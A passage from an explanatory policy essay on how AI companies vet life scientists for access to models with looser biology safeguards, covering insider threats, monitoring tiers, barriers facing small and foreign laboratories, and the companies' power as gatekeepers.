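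|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Mythos models require 30 days of stored data by default |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research fits their institutional mission | Mainline models, for the uses in the approved application | The customer oversees access and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours |
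| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | Everyday work such as data analysis, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Stricter than for Research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Approved organisations that pass a further review | Frontier biological work, including with the newest Rosalind model | Less strict than for Discovery |

Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities and monitors how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times.

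The programmes mainly help with the third sample request, for an unlisted intermediate or technique. OpenAI's systems block the general public from getting help troubleshooting some virus experiments, but GPT-Rosalind is intended partly for troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's approved uses also include developing vaccines, diagnostics and other medical countermeasures, and biosafety and biosecurity work. A vaccine maker could therefore get help that a public filter would have to block.

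OpenAI's approval covers only internal work by authorised staff, so a biotechnology company can't put GPT-Rosalind in a product it sells. Approval for Discovery doesn't include the Research models, and one laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone else with an email address at the same university. An owner or administrator has to accept the terms before anyone can start.

Vetting therefore lets a company partly check a user's purpose. An approved application works like a declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the user states what they intend to do and reviewers can compare that with later behaviour. If a laboratory approved for malaria research starts asking how to increase the yield of a toxin, the company has a reason to investigate, whereas it would learn much less from the same question asked by an anonymous user.

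### Insiders with credentials

A person who passes every check can still misuse the access. Carol Anne Bond, from the Supreme Court case, was a microbiologist who stole one of the chemicals she used from her employer. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist, Bruce Ivins, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. The users in Anthropic's five cases were also working scientists, some with apparent access to dangerous viruses.

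Experts who pass verification need less help from AI than novices do, but they are closer to being able to use it. Verification excludes most of the people who could do little with that help, but the small group that remains could do a great deal with it. The average verified user is much safer than the average anonymous one, although the worst verified user may be more dangerous than the worst anonymous one.

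OpenAI tries to deal with this by requiring institutions to supervise their own staff. Its terms ask customers to confirm that they have policies on misconduct, a way to report it, and basic controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must watch for insider threats and oversee the programme. Dario Amodei has proposed something similar for Anthropic, saying that AI companies can "piggyback" on the protocols that drug companies already use for dangerous material.

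Relying on a customer's internal controls is sensible when the customer is a company with a biosafety office and an experienced security team. It is much weaker when the institution itself is seeking weapons. A state laboratory with a secret weapons programme could appoint a security lead, pass every internal review and report nothing. The AI company then has to rely on its own monitoring and outside intelligence, since the customer's written promises add almost no assurance.

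OpenAI gives Rosalind's Discovery users a less capable model with stricter monitoring, and its Research users the strongest model with lighter monitoring. This choice is debatable. Research users are probably more trustworthy on average because they go through extra review, so lighter monitoring spares them needless interruptions. But a malicious insider at a Research organisation would have the strongest model and face fewer checks. Reviewing Research conversations afterwards, without blocking them in real time, would reduce that risk with little disruption to honest scientists.

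Monitoring also requires storing conversations, which some customers don't want. Anthropic plans to let customers hold these records themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a no-storage agreement may keep it for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. A drug company that considers its unpublished compounds too sensitive to store elsewhere may have to wait for the new system.

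### Small, foreign and independent laboratories

The checks that make a large institution trustworthy are expensive for a small one. A start-up with five scientists can't easily separate duties or appoint someone to watch for insider threats. OpenAI's terms for mainline models also require most customers to cover the company's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of their access. A small laboratory may not apply because, unlike a large drug company, it doesn't have lawyers to assess that risk.

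The LessWrong forum post *Mythos the rise of AGI* argues that biology should not be "limited to the companies that can pay for it". Its author hopes that wider access would lead to treatments for diseases that affect only a few people a year. Price is part of the barrier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both lowered it for academics. OpenAI offers free Rosalind seats to qualifying laboratories at American universities. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team plan for principal investigators at academic and non-profit institutions, and credits of up to $50,000 per project.

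Cheaper access doesn't help a scientist who cannot get verified at all. OpenAI's programmes vet organisations, so an independent researcher has nobody to vouch for them. Some legitimate biologists would lose out, though probably few of them need the most sensitive help, since work that requires it usually takes a proper laboratory. Retired experts, journalists who cover biosecurity and volunteers who build screening software are harder cases, because they may need sensitive information but have no laboratory.

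Geography has also been a large barrier. GPT-Rosalind was available only to American business customers when it launched in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The academic plan is still only for American universities, so foreign universities have to apply as ordinary business customers.

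AI companies have reasons to be cautious about giving verified access to foreign laboratories. A company in San Francisco can verify a laboratory at Stanford more easily than one in a country where it has no staff and can't read the public records. Export law may also restrict what it can tell foreign users. But many laboratories abroad study diseases that are common where they work and rare in the United States, and excluding them would hold back the defensive research that verified access should protect.

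Exclusion also makes real threats harder to find. If honest researchers have to hide their location to use a model, as may have happened in Anthropic's five cases, a hidden location is much weaker evidence of bad intent. A realistic way for foreign laboratories to get access would give them less reason to hide their location, so a hidden location would be stronger evidence.

A lower tier of access is probably the best compromise. A small or unfamiliar laboratory could get help with a named project under close monitoring, and earn wider access if no problems arose. OpenAI's Discovery tier already works somewhat like this for established organisations. Extending the idea to a three-person laboratory in Kampala would mean accepting local evidence, such as a reference from a national health ministry or a licence to hold certain pathogens.

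### AI companies as gatekeepers

Verified access gives private companies a power over research that governments and universities have usually held. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting a new version. A company needs to be able to act quickly if it suspects misuse. But a laboratory that has built a two-year project around a model could lose access because of a false alarm, and the terms for mainline models include no independent appeal.

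Anthropic has an additional conflict of interest because it decides which outside scientists may use its best biology model while its own staff now work in the same field. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, says the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic has also announced plans for drug programmes, bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and appointed the chief executive of the drug company Novartis to its board.

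Anthropic says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery and the company is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Its head of life sciences said it would focus on early work in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive. Deutscher suggests it may license discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. These statements make a direct conflict less likely, but a start-up working on the same neglected disease would still be applying to a possible rival.

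Jeremy Howard of the AI research group Fast AI argued that Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development widened the gap between Anthropic and independent researchers, because Anthropic's own teams worked without it. The same could happen in biology. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused a laboratory access to protect its own projects, but outsiders would have no way to find out if it had.

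Companies also control most of the evidence that justifies the restrictions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the Financial Times (in an article carried by The Irish Times) that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Researchers whose work is blocked therefore have to take the company's word that the danger is real and that the restriction fits it.

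DNA suppliers also screen customers, but a customer wrongly refused by one supplier can usually try another. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a mistaken refusal matters more. If these companies published their criteria for verified access, the number of applications they refused and the usual waiting time, outsiders could notice if small or foreign laboratories were at a disadvantage. An outside panel could hear appeals without seeing in detail how the filters work.

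A public body could also do the vetting. Governments already register laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and some also check the staff. If AI companies accepted that registration, a scientist would not have to disclose unpublished plans to a company with its own drug programme. However, registration is slow, and because it was designed for people who handle organisms, it would leave out many computational biologists. If every AI company accepted the same credential, an impostor who fooled the registry could also use all of their models.
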